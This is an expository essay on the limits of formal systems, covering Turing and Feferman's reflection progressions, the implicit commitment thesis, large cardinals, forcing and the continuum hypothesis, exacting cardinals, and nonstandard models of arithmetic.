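Turing's proof does not need the infinitely many consistency axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the same result follows from an odd description of the first theory, PA. For example, a program could list PA's axioms while searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and add 0 = 1 to the list if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. But the sentence stating that this list is consistent implies the conjecture, so adding that one sentence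 as an axiom is enough to prove it. Turing's proof goes as far as ω + 1 only because ω is the first ordinal with more than one notation.

We gain much less with the plain notation for ω, whose program outputs the notation for n on input n. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it already proves everything that T(ω + 1) proves. The same holds for much later stages with equally plain notations.

### Consistency and reflection

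Instead of Con(T), we could add a reflection principle. The local reflection principle for T is the infinite set of axioms "if T proves A, then A", one for each sentence A. When A is 0 = 1, the axiom is equivalent to Con(T), so local reflection is at least as strong as consistency. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove all these axioms.

The theory S = PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but not sound, shows the difference. Con(S) is true, but the reflection axiom for S "if S proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent" is false. Halbach (2026) uses S in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* as an example of a theory that is incompatible with its own consistency. S proves that PA is inconsistent and, since S contains PA, that S is inconsistent too. S + Con(S) is therefore inconsistent, even though Con(S) is true.

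For PA, one round of local reflection proves the consistency of every T(n). It gives Con(PA) directly. If T(1), which is PA + Con(PA), were inconsistent, then PA would prove ¬Con(PA), and by reflection PA would be inconsistent, which we have just ruled out. So T(1) is consistent, and the same reasoning works for T(2), T(3) and so on.

Repeatedly adding a form of local reflection does not eventually prove every true sentence of the form "for every number there is another number such that ...", even with the freedom to choose any notation. Turing had hoped it would. Let T* be PA with every true Π1 sentence as an additional axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that T* contains every stage of the progression. Suppose T* contains T(a), and consider the reflection axiom "if T(a) proves A, then A". If T(a) proves A, so does T*. If T(a) does not prove A, then "T(a) does not prove A" is a true Π1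 sentence and therefore an axiom of T*. In both cases, T* proves the reflection axiom.

T* does not prove Goodstein's theorem, for example. Suppose it did, with the help of a true Π1 sentence B. Take a program that runs the Goodstein sequence from a given starting number while looking for a counterexample to B, and stops when the sequence reaches 0 or it finds a counterexample. PA could then prove that this program stops for every starting number. Since B has no counterexample, the program runs until the sequence reaches 0. But as the starting number grows, Goodstein sequences eventually last longer than any program that PA can prove always stops.

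### Feferman's theorem

In 1962 Solomon Feferman found that a stronger principle removes this limit. For each formula φ(x), the uniform reflection principle for T has the axiom "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Local reflection deals with one sentence at a time, but with uniform reflection, once we show that T proves φ(n) for every n, we can conclude that φ(n) holds for every n. PA can verify that, for each particular Goodstein sequence, it has a proof that the sequence reaches 0. One round of uniform reflection therefore proves Goodstein's theorem, which no amount of local reflection can do.

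Feferman proved that if we start with PA and keep adding uniform reflection, then for every true arithmetical sentence there is a notation whose theory proves it. The notation can always be for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). The original proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give simpler ones, including this:

1. Given a sentence A, write a program that puts numbers in an order. If A is true, nobody can move to earlier and earlier numbers forever. If A is false, somebody can.
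2. PA proves A if we add a principle of induction along this ordering.
3. If we iterate uniform reflection along the ordering and then once more, we can prove this principle of induction.

The result is a proof of A, but as in Turing's proof, the ordering has A built into it.

Pakhomov and colleagues also find how many steps are needed, which depends on how often a sentence switches between "for every" and "there is". If it has the form "for every ... there is ... for every ...", an ordering of length ω + 1 is enough, and two more switches raise this to ω² + 1. The twin prime conjecture has an even simpler form, so if it is true, length ω + 1 is enough. With Kleene's notations, the ordinals needed are somewhat larger but always below ω^ω, and no smaller bound works for every true sentence.

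### Why no machine can use this to become complete

A program can write Turing's notation for any Π1 sentence, true or false. But no program can pick out the correct notations, because it could then list all the true Π1 sentences and solve the halting problem. Identifying the correct notations therefore requires knowledge that was missing from the axioms. A single correct notation can't be enough for every true Π1 sentence either, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a consistent theory with mechanically listable axioms that proves them all.

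A mistake in this choice can produce an inconsistent theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). The theory for lim(e) is then inconsistent because it contains its own consistency as an axiom.

According to Wolchover's interview with Rachael Alvir, Gödel often discussed an infinite sequence of ever stronger systems in which every well-formulated question might have an answer. Such sequences exist for arithmetic. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) recounts Feferman's proof that some paths through the ordinal notations settle every arithmetical sentence. But identifying such a path is harder than identifying all the arithmetical truths.

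A more cautious machine could use a new ordering only after an earlier stage has proved the corresponding principle of induction. Logicians call such progressions autonomous. This restriction protects a machine that starts from PA against tricks like Turing's, but it also means that a program can list everything the machine will prove. Gödel's first theorem applies to that list, just as it applies to Lucas's machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences.

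The logician Torkel Franzén discussed these results in the book *Inexhaustibility* and in an article, both from 2004. The title refers to our ability to extend any theory we recognise as sound to a stronger one that we have equally good reason to accept. In the article, which Pakhomov and colleagues quote, Franzén calls Feferman's theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic". Intensionality here means that the strength of a reflection principle depends on how we describe a theory as well as on its axioms. Franzén's assessment seems right, since we learn a lot from the theorem about descriptions of theories but do not get a method for finding new arithmetical truths.

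### Does accepting a theory commit us to more than it proves?

Even with plain notations, we need a reason to add the new axioms. Feferman described the larger theories as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory", a view philosophers call the implicit commitment thesis. It would be odd to rely on PA while doubting that it is consistent or thinking that it might prove something false.

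The usual argument is that PA's axioms are true and its rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. But PA cannot define truth for its own sentences, so this argument needs an added truth predicate and axioms about it. Someone who accepts these additions has accepted a theory stronger than PA, and it is no longer clear that the commitment was implicit in PA.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, avoid truth and make two assumptions instead:

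- If we can easily turn proofs in one theory into proofs in another and back, and a weak theory can verify this, both theories carry the same commitments.
- If a weak theory can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, anyone who accepts that theory is committed to "φ(n) for every n".

For any text p and number n, PA proves "if p is a proof in PA of φ(n), then φ(n)". If p is such a proof, PA proves φ(n), and if not, PA proves that it is not. Adding all these sentences to PA as axioms therefore does not change what it proves, so by the first assumption the commitments stay the same. By the second assumption, we are also committed to the general claim "for every p and n, if p is a proof in PA of φ(n), then φ(n)", which is uniform reflection.

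A sceptic can reject the argument's combination of assumptions. The second assumption is plausible for axioms that we accept because we understand a general principle behind them, but less plausible once the list contains theorems relabelled as axioms.

Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, argues only for local reflection, and only for theories whose axioms are mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. If there were mathematical grounds for doubting "if T proves A, then A", there would be a plausible scenario in which T proves A but A is false. One of T's axioms would also be false in that scenario, so there would be grounds for doubting that axiom. Brauer also requires that we recognise the axioms under a particular description. This rules out Turing's trick, because someone who is certain of PA need not recognise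 the program that might add 0 = 1 as a description of PA.

Brauer doubts that the same argument works for theories that are less than certain, which may well include ZFC. But a weaker conclusion still seems reasonable: a reasoner that is 99% sure that all of ZFC's axioms are true should be at least 99% sure that ZFC is consistent.

The philosopher Walter Dean objects that some coherent views of arithmetic justify a theory and nothing stronger. On Daniel Isaacson's view, for example, PA captures what we can see to be true just by understanding the natural numbers. Someone who accepts PA for this reason need not accept Con(PA), which would require ideas from outside arithmetic. Dean also points out that reflection principles are equivalent to strong forms of induction on ordinals. For PA, uniform reflection amounts to induction up to ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. It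 is not obvious that everyone who accepts ordinary induction has already accepted this.

Dean's other example is William Tait's finitism, which justifies a theory weaker than PA. Brauer replies that the thesis does not apply to such finitists, because they cannot recognise that they accept the whole theory. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view undermines the fully general thesis, but defends a slightly weaker version for reasoners like us.

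Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that people who use a theory only as a tool have weaker commitments than people who accept it as a foundation. A mathematician who accepts Lean proofs of Π1 sentences without believing in inaccessible cardinals is using Lean's theory only as a tool.

Halbach raises a different problem, which is that repeated reflection can turn a reasonable-looking theory into an inconsistent one. One example adds a truth predicate to PA, with axioms such as "the negation of a sentence is true exactly if the sentence is not true". These axioms apply even to sentences that contain the word "true". The theory proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. If we add the axiom that everything this theory proves is true, and keep repeating this step, the theory still proves only true arithmetical sentences after any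 finite number of steps, but it is inconsistent at stage ω + 1.

If one replies that the original theory was not reasonable after all, then a reasoner would have to examine all the later stages before accepting the first, and no general method can do that. Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion" in which we informally add a theory of truth, use it to prove that our axioms are sound, and then forget that we added it.

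These problems suggest that a machine should not have a general rule of adding reflection principles to whatever theory it currently accepts. Such a rule would make PA + ¬Con(PA) inconsistent at the first step.

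## Can large cardinals and other new axioms settle what ZFC leaves open?

Adding consistency statements to ZFC settles more questions about whole numbers, but not the continuum hypothesis. In a 1947 essay on that hypothesis, Gödel proposed looking for new axioms about sets to strengthen ZFC, especially axioms asserting that very large sets exist.

In *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, Koellner (2009) writes that in 1939 Gödel thought a certain question about sets was very probably absolutely undecidable, meaning that no axioms we could justify would ever settle it. By 1946 Gödel was considering the opposite possibility, that large cardinal axioms might settle every question about sets.

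Gödel recognised two kinds of reason for accepting a new axiom. An axiom has intrinsic support if it spells out what we already mean by a set. On the usual picture, sets form in stages that never end, and each stage contains every set whose members all appeared earlier. It would be arbitrary if the stages stopped where ZFC can no longer prove that there are more, which is an argument for an inaccessible cardinal. An axiom has extrinsic support if it is fruitful, for example because it solves old problems or has consequences that we can confirm in other ways, and physicists accept theories for similar reasons.

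Intrinsic reasons do not seem to justify very strong axioms. Koellner studies principles stating that whatever is true of the whole universe of sets is already true of some stage. (Set theorists call these reflection principles too, but they are not about provability.) On his reconstruction of Gödel's early view, these principles leave open whether every set is constructible. They therefore cannot prove that measurable cardinals exist, since that would imply that some sets are not constructible.

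### From inaccessible to Woodin cardinals

A large cardinal is usually an uncountable size that resembles the smallest infinity in some way. For example, an uncountable cardinal κ is measurable if we can call every subset of κ either "large" or "small" so that:

- a set is large exactly if its complement is small;
- every set with only one member is small;
- combining fewer than κ small sets gives a small set.

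The natural numbers have a labelling like this, with "fewer than κ" meaning "finitely many".

There is an equivalent definition that is easier to extend. Let V be the universe of all sets. An elementary embedding j of V into a class M assigns a member j(x) of M to every set x, in such a way that whatever is true of x in V is true of j(x) in M. If j changes anything, there is a smallest ordinal κ that it moves, called its critical point, and j(κ) is larger than κ. A cardinal is measurable exactly if it is the critical point of such an embedding. Stronger axioms require M to be more like V. In this table, V_α means the collection of sets formed before stage α:

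| Cardinal | What the axiom asserts, roughly |
|---|---|
| Inaccessible | Taking all subsets of smaller sets, or combining fewer than κ of them, never produces a set of size κ |
| Measurable | κ is the critical point of an embedding of V into some M |
| Woodin | For every set A of ordinals below κ, there is an α below κ such that, for each stage below κ, some embedding with critical point α leaves A unchanged up to that stage and has an M that agrees with V that far |
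| Supercompact | For every λ, some embedding with critical point κ has an M that contains every sequence of λ of its own members |
| Extendible | For every α above κ, some embedding of V_α into a later V_β has critical point κ |
| I3, and the stronger I2, I1 and I0 | Some V_λ has an embedding into itself that moves something |

ZFC with any of these axioms proves the consistency of ZFC with the ones above it. For example, every measurable cardinal κ is inaccessible, and it is still inaccessible in M. Since κ is smaller than j(κ), M has an inaccessible cardinal below j(κ), so V must have one below κ. V_κ is therefore a model of ZFC that contains an inaccessible cardinal, which shows that ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is consistent.

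Dana Scott used embeddings in 1961 to show that a measurable cardinal rules out Gödel's axiom V = L, which states that every set is constructible. Suppose that V = L, and let κ be the smallest measurable cardinal. Then every set in M is also constructible, and M must be the whole of V. But the smallest measurable cardinal is κ in V and j(κ) in M, a contradiction.

The obvious limit of this process is an embedding of V into itself. William Reinhardt proposed it in his 1968 doctoral thesis, but Kenneth Kunen soon proved that it contradicts the axiom of choice. Kunen's theorem also rules out any embedding of V_(λ+2) into itself other than the identity.

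### Do natural theories line up in one order?

Logicians use consistency strength to compare theories that do not include one another. A theory S is no stronger than a theory T if a fixed base theory, such as ZFC, proves that if T is consistent, then so is S. The familiar large cardinals are all comparable in this way, though there is no obvious reason why they should be, since they come from areas as different as measure theory and the colouring of graphs. Many other theories that mathematicians have proposed for their own sake are comparable too. John Steel describes this pattern as "one road upward".

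Logicians can easily construct exceptions from sentences like Rosser's, but most people dismiss them as artificial. Hamkins's *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022) looks for more natural ones. It starts with a program e that searches for a proof, in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, that e's outputs do not match some finite table. If e finds such a proof, it outputs that table. If the theory is consistent, e never finds one, because the theory could then verify e's run and prove that the outputs do match. So for any finite table, it is consistent with the theory that e outputs that table.

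Let f(n) be e's output on input n, and consider the statements "there are f(1) inaccessible cardinals" and "there are f(2) inaccessible cardinals". ZFC cannot prove that the consistency of either implies the consistency of the other, because it cannot rule out f(1) < f(2) or f(1) > f(2).

One might object that f(1) and f(2) do not exist, because e never outputs anything if the theory is consistent. Hamkins therefore gives another version, in which there are at least as many measurable cardinals as steps that a program like e takes on input n. Anyone who believes that the corresponding theory, with infinitely many measurable cardinals, is consistent will conclude that the program runs forever. The statements then all mean that there are infinitely many measurable cardinals, but their consistency strengths are still incomparable because ZFC cannot prove that the program runs forever. As with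 Turing's notations, the result depends on how we describe a number.

These examples still seem contrived, but Hamkins makes a good point that nobody has defined "natural", so it is too easy to use the word to exclude counterexamples. He suggests that we instead state which mathematical features we want. Also, the usual way to compare two theories is to prove the consistency of one in the other, which can show that they are comparable but not that they are incomparable. The single order is therefore a striking pattern among the axioms people have studied rather than a theorem about all reasonable axioms.

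### Games and definable sets of real numbers

The greatest success of large cardinals concerns sets of real numbers. The interval from 0 to 3 has length 3, and Lebesgue measure extends length to much more complicated sets. The axiom of choice implies that some sets are not measurable, but the proof does not define any particular one, so we might hope that every set we can define is measurable.

Projective sets are the sets we get from closed sets by repeatedly taking complements and projections. A closed set contains the limits of all its convergent sequences, and a projection is like the shadow that a solid object casts on a plane. Nikolai Luzin proved in 1917 that the projections of closed sets are measurable. He could not prove that all projective sets are measurable, and in 1925 he predicted that nobody would ever know whether they are.

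ZFC does not settle whether every projective set is Lebesgue measurable. If V = L, some fairly simple projective set is not measurable. Assuming that there is an inaccessible cardinal, Robert Solovay constructed a model of ZFC in which every projective set is measurable.

The solution came from infinite games. Each game is defined by a set A of infinite sequences of natural numbers. Two players take turns naming a number, forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence is in A. The game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy. The axiom of choice implies that some of these games are not determined. Projective determinacy is the axiom that the game is determined whenever A is projective.

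Projective determinacy implies that all projective sets are measurable. One proof uses games in which one player tries to name a point of a given set while the other tries to cover that point with intervals of small total length. The axiom also implies that every uncountable projective set has as many members as there are real numbers.

In the 1980s, Donald Martin and John Steel proved that infinitely many Woodin cardinals imply projective determinacy. Woodin showed that something close to this assumption is necessary, because projective determinacy implies that, for every n, ZFC with n Woodin cardinals is consistent. If we accept these axioms, then Luzin was wrong.

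Settling the classical questions about projective sets is not enough to justify an axiom, since V = L also settles them, usually with the opposite answers. A better argument for Woodin cardinals is that someone who accepts them can still study the constructible sets and prove everything about them that follows from V = L, whereas V = L rules out measurable cardinals. Projective determinacy also gives a uniform theory of the projective sets that extends what ZFC proves about the simplest ones. Koellner finds the case compelling. It is strong for anyone who accepts extrinsic reasons, but it would not convince someone who thinks an axiom has to be evident.

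*Any function I can actually write down is measurable, right?* (2025) shows that these questions are close to ordinary analysis. It gives explicit functions of real numbers whose measurability ZFC does not settle. It also explains that if suitable large cardinals exist, all "reasonably definable" functions are measurable.

### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. The continuum hypothesis (CH) states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The infinite sizes, from smallest to largest, are called ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers. CH therefore states that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

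Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute CH if ZFC is consistent. In his constructible universe L, each stage adds only those subsets of the previous stage that a formula can define from sets already there. Every real number in L appears at a countable stage. There are ℵ₁ such stages, and each adds only countably many real numbers, so L has only ℵ₁ of them. L satisfies ZFC and CH, so we could turn a refutation of CH from ZFC into a contradiction in ZFC.

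Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove CH either. His method, called forcing, adds new sets to a model:

1. Start with a countable collection M of sets that satisfies the axioms of ZFC. (Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves that finitely many of its axioms always have such a model.)
2. Plan to add ℵ₂ new real numbers, as M counts them, each an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A condition is a finite table that fixes finitely many of their digits.
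3. Consider every requirement in M that we can always meet by extending a condition. M is countable, so we can go through these requirements one at a time, adding digits to meet each one.
4. That two of the new numbers differ somewhere is such a requirement, because a finite table always leaves room for another digit. So all the new numbers are different.
5. Add the new numbers to M, together with the sets that we can build from them. The result satisfies ZFC. An argument about finite tables shows that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ have not changed, so there are at least ℵ₂ real numbers and CH is false.

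With different conditions, forcing can also make CH true, by adding a list of all the real numbers that has length ℵ₁.

Gödel had hoped that large cardinals would help here, but in 1967 Azriel Levy and Solovay showed that measurable cardinals do not. Suppose that κ is measurable and that we use a forcing with fewer than κ conditions. Let A be any subset of κ in the enlarged universe:

1. For each α below κ, ask which conditions guarantee that α is in A. There are fewer than κ possible answers, because κ is inaccessible.
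2. The answers divide κ into fewer than κ pieces. At least one piece B is large, because κ is not a combination of fewer than κ small sets.
3. All the members of B have the same answer, so either they are all in A or none of them is.
4. If they are all in A, call A large, and otherwise call it small. This gives a labelling of all the subsets of κ, so κ is still measurable.

Forcing can make CH true or false with far fewer than κ conditions. So if ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes CH. Lücke and Poveda (2026) note in *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* that Hamkins extended such results to other large cardinals, including Woodin and supercompact cardinals.

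If there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, forcing cannot change any answer about projective sets. This holds even though large cardinals provide more ways to extend the universe, as Koellner (2013) points out in *Notes to Large Cardinals and Determinacy*. CH is different because it concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, not just definable ones.

### Two programmes with opposite answers

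Forcing axioms state that many of the objects forcing could add already exist. One of the strongest is Martin's Maximum, which Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah introduced in the 1980s. It states that, for a very wide class of forcings and any ℵ₁ requirements, V already contains an object that meets all the requirements at once. This refutes CH. If there were only ℵ₁ real numbers, we could require a real number to differ from each of them, and V would then contain a real number that differs from every real number, which is impossible. A longer argument shows that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

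In the 1990s, Woodin introduced a different axiom, (*), which also implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers. BCFocus' *Natural axioms for mathematics and the continuum problem* explains its appeal partly by maximality, which means roughly that any statement of a suitable form that forcing could make true is already true. David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved in 2021 that MM⁺⁺, a stronger version of Martin's Maximum, implies (*).

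According to a magazine report quoted in *A Note On Mathematical Axioms (With Regard To Sizes Of Infinity)*, the proof that MM⁺⁺ implies (*) makes both axioms more likely to be true. Logic alone supports this conclusion only for (*), which must be at least as likely as MM⁺⁺ if MM⁺⁺ implies it. The theorem also means that MM⁺⁺ is false if (*) is false. It supports MM⁺⁺ only indirectly, by showing that two ideas with different origins fit together.

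Woodin used to argue against CH but now works on a programme that would make it true. V = L settles CH and most other questions that forcing leaves open, but it is incompatible with measurable cardinals. Woodin hopes to find a similar universe, Ultimate-L, that allows all the large cardinals. Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) explains that he does not need a separate construction for each large cardinal, because a suitable model for a supercompact cardinal would automatically include the larger ones. The axiom V = Ultimate-L implies CH, but nobody has yet constructed the kind of model the programme needs.

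The programme depends on how much of the universe we can define. A set is ordinal definable if some formula defines it using only ordinals as parameters, and HOD is the class of sets that are ordinal definable along with all their members, their members' members and so on. *The Contingent HOD Dichotomy* (Hamkins and Yao, 2026) explains that definability is not definable in set theory, because otherwise we could define the smallest undefinable ordinal. Ordinal definability is definable, however, because it is enough to consider definitions inside some V_θ.

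Woodin proved that, if there is an extendible cardinal, V and HOD either largely agree about infinite sizes above that cardinal or disagree drastically. His HOD Conjecture is that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that they agree. If the conjecture is true, someone could settle it by finding that proof. Its negation is a consistency statement, so if the conjecture is false, we could refute it only by assuming the consistency of something stronger.

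Neither programme has a decisive advantage. Forcing axioms are further developed and have many applications, while Ultimate-L would give a much more complete theory if it succeeds. Both are meant to be compatible with large cardinals. Judging axioms by their fruitfulness may therefore support two incompatible theories, and it is not obvious how to choose between them in that case.

### Exacting cardinals

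Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024), in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*, introduced two new kinds of large cardinal that threaten Woodin's programme. A cardinal λ is exacting if every later stage V_α has a part X with these properties:

- X contains λ and every member of V_λ, and whatever is true of its members in X is true of them in V_α;
- some embedding of X into V_α moves an ordinal below λ, but not λ itself.

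Replacing X with the whole of V_α would give a cardinal that the axiom of choice rules out.

If there is an exacting cardinal, some sets are not in HOD. Every exacting cardinal λ is the limit of a sequence of smaller ordinals c₀, c₁, c₂, .... If every set were in HOD, we could define one such sequence from λ. The embedding that makes λ exacting does not move λ, so it would not move this sequence or any of its members. For large enough n, it would then map V_(cₙ+2) into itself while moving something, which Kunen's theorem rules out.

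This conclusion does not refute the HOD Conjecture, because V and HOD can differ and still agree about infinite sizes. But if ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, Woodin's conjectures about HOD and Ultimate-L are false. As of September 2026, Lücke and Poveda still list as open whether ZFC rules out this combination. They also show that an exacting cardinal λ remains exacting after any forcing with fewer than λ conditions, so exacting cardinals do not settle CH either.

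Ultraexacting cardinals satisfy one more condition and behave even more strangely. ZFC with an ultraexacting cardinal is consistent if and only if ZFC with I0 is. Adding a much weaker axiom to a strong one usually gains little, but if we add a measurable cardinal above an ultraexacting one, we can prove that ZFC with a proper class of I0 embeddings is consistent. Aguilera and colleagues think this challenges the usual picture, in which large cardinal axioms increase in strength step by step.

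*Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025), a later paper by the same three authors and Gabriel Goldberg, shows that exacting cardinals are not especially strong on their own, with a consistency strength between I3 and I2. It also shows that an exacting cardinal *below* an extendible one need not refute the HOD Conjecture.

Woodin rejects the expectation that the opposite combination is consistent as well. "I don't buy it at all", he told Quanta Magazine. In 2026, Goldberg gave a reason for caution. He and Douglas Blue had defined "cover exacting" cardinals, which are somewhat stronger than exacting ones and are supported by much the same arguments. They are consistent if I0 is, but Blue and Goldberg proved that none can exist above an extendible cardinal. *On cover exacting cardinals* (Lücke and Poveda, 2026) extended this result in November by replacing the extendible cardinal with a much weaker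 one, an ω₁-strongly compact cardinal.

So two axioms can look natural and each be consistent with ZFC, yet contradict each other. This weakens the case against the HOD Conjecture, because showing that exacting and extendible cardinals are separately consistent is not enough. But it also supports Aguilera and colleagues' point that set theorists may have to give up the idea that all large cardinal axioms are compatible. In *Large infinities and definable sets*, Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2026) conjecture that ZFC with I0 proves the consistency of an exacting cardinal above an extendible one. A proof would refute the HOD Conjecture for anyone who accepts that I0 is consistent.

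### Does the continuum hypothesis have an answer?

Some philosophers and set theorists doubt that the questions ZFC leaves open have objective answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013) uses "pluralism" for the view that independence results largely undermine set theory as an objective subject.

Hamkins takes the more positive view that there are many universes of sets, and that CH is true in some and false in others. He argued in 2012 that we already have the answer to the continuum problem, because we know in detail how forcing makes CH true or false. He also argued that if someone proposed an "obvious" axiom that implied CH, we would not accept it as obvious, because we have too much experience of universes where CH fails.

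Some questions behave differently from CH. Hamkins and Yao show that in some models of ZFC, forcing can make the axiom V = HOD true or false as we like. In others, it is false and remains false in every universe we can reach by forcing or by undoing a forcing. We can therefore use a multiverse theory to learn much more about a statement than that ZFC does not settle it.

But the mathematics of forcing does not show that these universes are equally real. Cohen's construction begins with a countable model, and someone who believes in a single universe can accept every step. Hamkins also allows universes with different natural numbers, where the answer to whether some programs halt differs between universes. That is harder to accept than pluralism about CH. A multiverse that includes only universes related by forcing avoids this problem, because forcing never changes the natural numbers.

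Feferman thought CH is not a definite mathematical question. He held that we have a clear idea of the natural numbers, but that the idea of an arbitrary subset of an infinite set is inherently vague. He proposed testing this in a system that uses ordinary logic for statements about the members of a given set, but does not assume that every statement about all sets is either true or false. Michael Rathjen proved in 2016 that such a system, even with the real numbers as a given set, does not prove "CH or not CH".

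This shows that Feferman's position is coherent, but someone who thinks every statement about sets is true or false has no reason to accept the system. The system does treat any particular statement about projective sets as definite, because such a statement is only about real numbers. Feferman, however, had doubts about the set of real numbers too.

Koellner argues that nobody has given a good reason to think that any particular statement is absolutely undecidable. He considers three candidates: CH, V = L and the measurability of all projective sets. Measurable cardinals refute V = L and Woodin cardinals settle the question about projective sets, which leaves CH. We can show that a statement is not absolutely undecidable by justifying one axiom that settles it, but to show that it is, we would have to describe everything that could ever count as a justification, and it is hard to see how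 anyone could.

This argument applies equally to people who are sure that CH has an answer. The history of the projective sets gives some reason for optimism, but Luzin's question turned out to have an answer that forcing cannot change, whereas forcing can change whether CH holds.

### Why believe that these axioms are consistent?

By the second incompleteness theorem, we can prove that a large cardinal axiom is consistent with ZFC only by using assumptions that go beyond ZFC plus that axiom. Inconsistency is a real concern, because Reinhardt's axiom looked like a natural continuation of weaker ones but was proved inconsistent with ZFC within a few years.

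There are three main reasons to trust the smaller large cardinals. First, set theorists have studied them in great detail for decades without finding a contradiction. Second, axioms with very different origins turn out to have the same consistency strength. For example, the axiom of determinacy states that the infinite games described above are determined for every set A. It contradicts the axiom of choice, but Woodin showed that ZF with this axiom is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is. Third, for cardinals up to Woodin cardinals and somewhat beyond, set theorists have built models resembling L that contain them. These models have such a clear and detailed structure that one would expect a contradiction to show up there. This isn't a proof of consistency, since the constructions assume that the cardinals exist.

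No such model is yet known for supercompact cardinals, so the evidence is weaker for them and for stronger axioms. It is weaker still for I3 and I1, which assert that there are embeddings only slightly smaller than those Kunen ruled out. For decades, many people took Kunen's theorem as a sign that these axioms were inconsistent too. Aguilera and colleagues report that opinion has gradually shifted as set theorists have studied the axioms more.

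Kunen's proof needs the axiom of choice, so one could keep Reinhardt cardinals by giving up choice. Goldberg (2021) studies what remains true of such cardinals in *Measurable cardinals and choiceless axioms*. Farmer Schlutzenberg has shown that ZF with an embedding of V_(λ+2) into itself is consistent if and only if ZFC with I0 is. In January 2026, McCallum presented a proof in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF* that an embedding of V_(λ+3) into itself, just one stage higher, contradicts ZF.

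If the proof is correct, Reinhardt cardinals are inconsistent even without the axiom of choice. The proof would also undermine one argument for the consistency of exacting cardinals above extendible ones, because that argument assumes that a kind of Reinhardt cardinal is consistent with ZF. But papers from later in 2026 still treat such cardinals as possibly consistent, so relying on the proof would be premature.

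It therefore makes sense to be confident in measurable and Woodin cardinals, less confident in supercompact and extendible ones, and quite uncertain near Kunen's limit. But even if all the axioms up to that limit are true, and set theorists agree on an axiom that settles CH, the resulting theory will be incomplete as long as a program can list its axioms.

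## Could a richer logic or language capture all mathematical truth?

We can strengthen a theory by enriching its logic as well as by adding axioms. PA and ZFC use first-order logic, in which "for every" and "there is" range only over the theory's objects, which are numbers in PA and sets in ZFC. A richer logic can express things that no first-order axioms can, so one might hope it would also settle more questions.

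A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. Gödel's completeness theorem, from 1929, shows that if a first-order sentence is true in every model of some axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. Here "completeness" describes the rules of logic, not a particular theory. So if PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, that sentence is true in some models of PA and false in others. This happens because PA's axioms are also true of structures other than the natural numbers, not because the rules of inference are too weak.

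### Nonstandard numbers

Add a new symbol c to the language of PA, with infinitely many new axioms:

c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, ...

These axioms are consistent with PA, for the following reason:

1. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms. Let k be the largest number that appears in them.
2. The standard numbers satisfy PA and all of these axioms if c stands for k + 1. So no such proof exists.
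3. By the completeness theorem, PA with all the new axioms has a model. In this model, c is larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other number that we can reach by counting.

The compactness theorem states that a set of first-order axioms has a model if every finite part of it does. It follows that no set of first-order axioms describes the standard numbers and nothing else, even if the set includes every true sentence of arithmetic.

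The new model contains the standard numbers, followed by c and its neighbours in a chain with no beginning or end: ..., c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2, .... The number 2c is in a later chain because it is larger than c + n for every standard n, and the number halfway between c and 2c is in a third chain.

Induction does not rule out nonstandard models, because PA has induction axioms only for properties that a formula can express. In a nonstandard model, no formula expresses the property of being standard. If one did, induction would imply that every number in the model is standard, since 0 is standard and x + 1 is standard whenever x is.

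PA + ¬Con(PA) is an example of what can go wrong. It is consistent, so it has a model, and in this model some number d satisfies the formula "d codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1". No standard number satisfies it, since PA is consistent. So d is nonstandard, and the "proof" it codes is not a real proof because it has a nonstandard number of symbols.

A program that searches for a contradiction in PA runs forever, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it halts. For every particular n, the theory also proves that the program has not halted by step n. A machine that relied on this theory would keep predicting that the program will halt, and no observation would ever refute that prediction.

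### An axiom that fixes the numbers

In second-order logic, variables can also stand for sets of objects. This lets us replace all of PA's induction axioms with one:

For every set P, if 0 is in P, and S(x) is in P whenever x is, then every number is in P.

This rules out nonstandard numbers, because the standard numbers form a set with these properties, whether or not a formula defines it. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that there is essentially only one structure in which this axiom is true, 0 is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. Given two such structures, N and M, we want to pair their members so that the zeros are partners and the successors of partners are partners.

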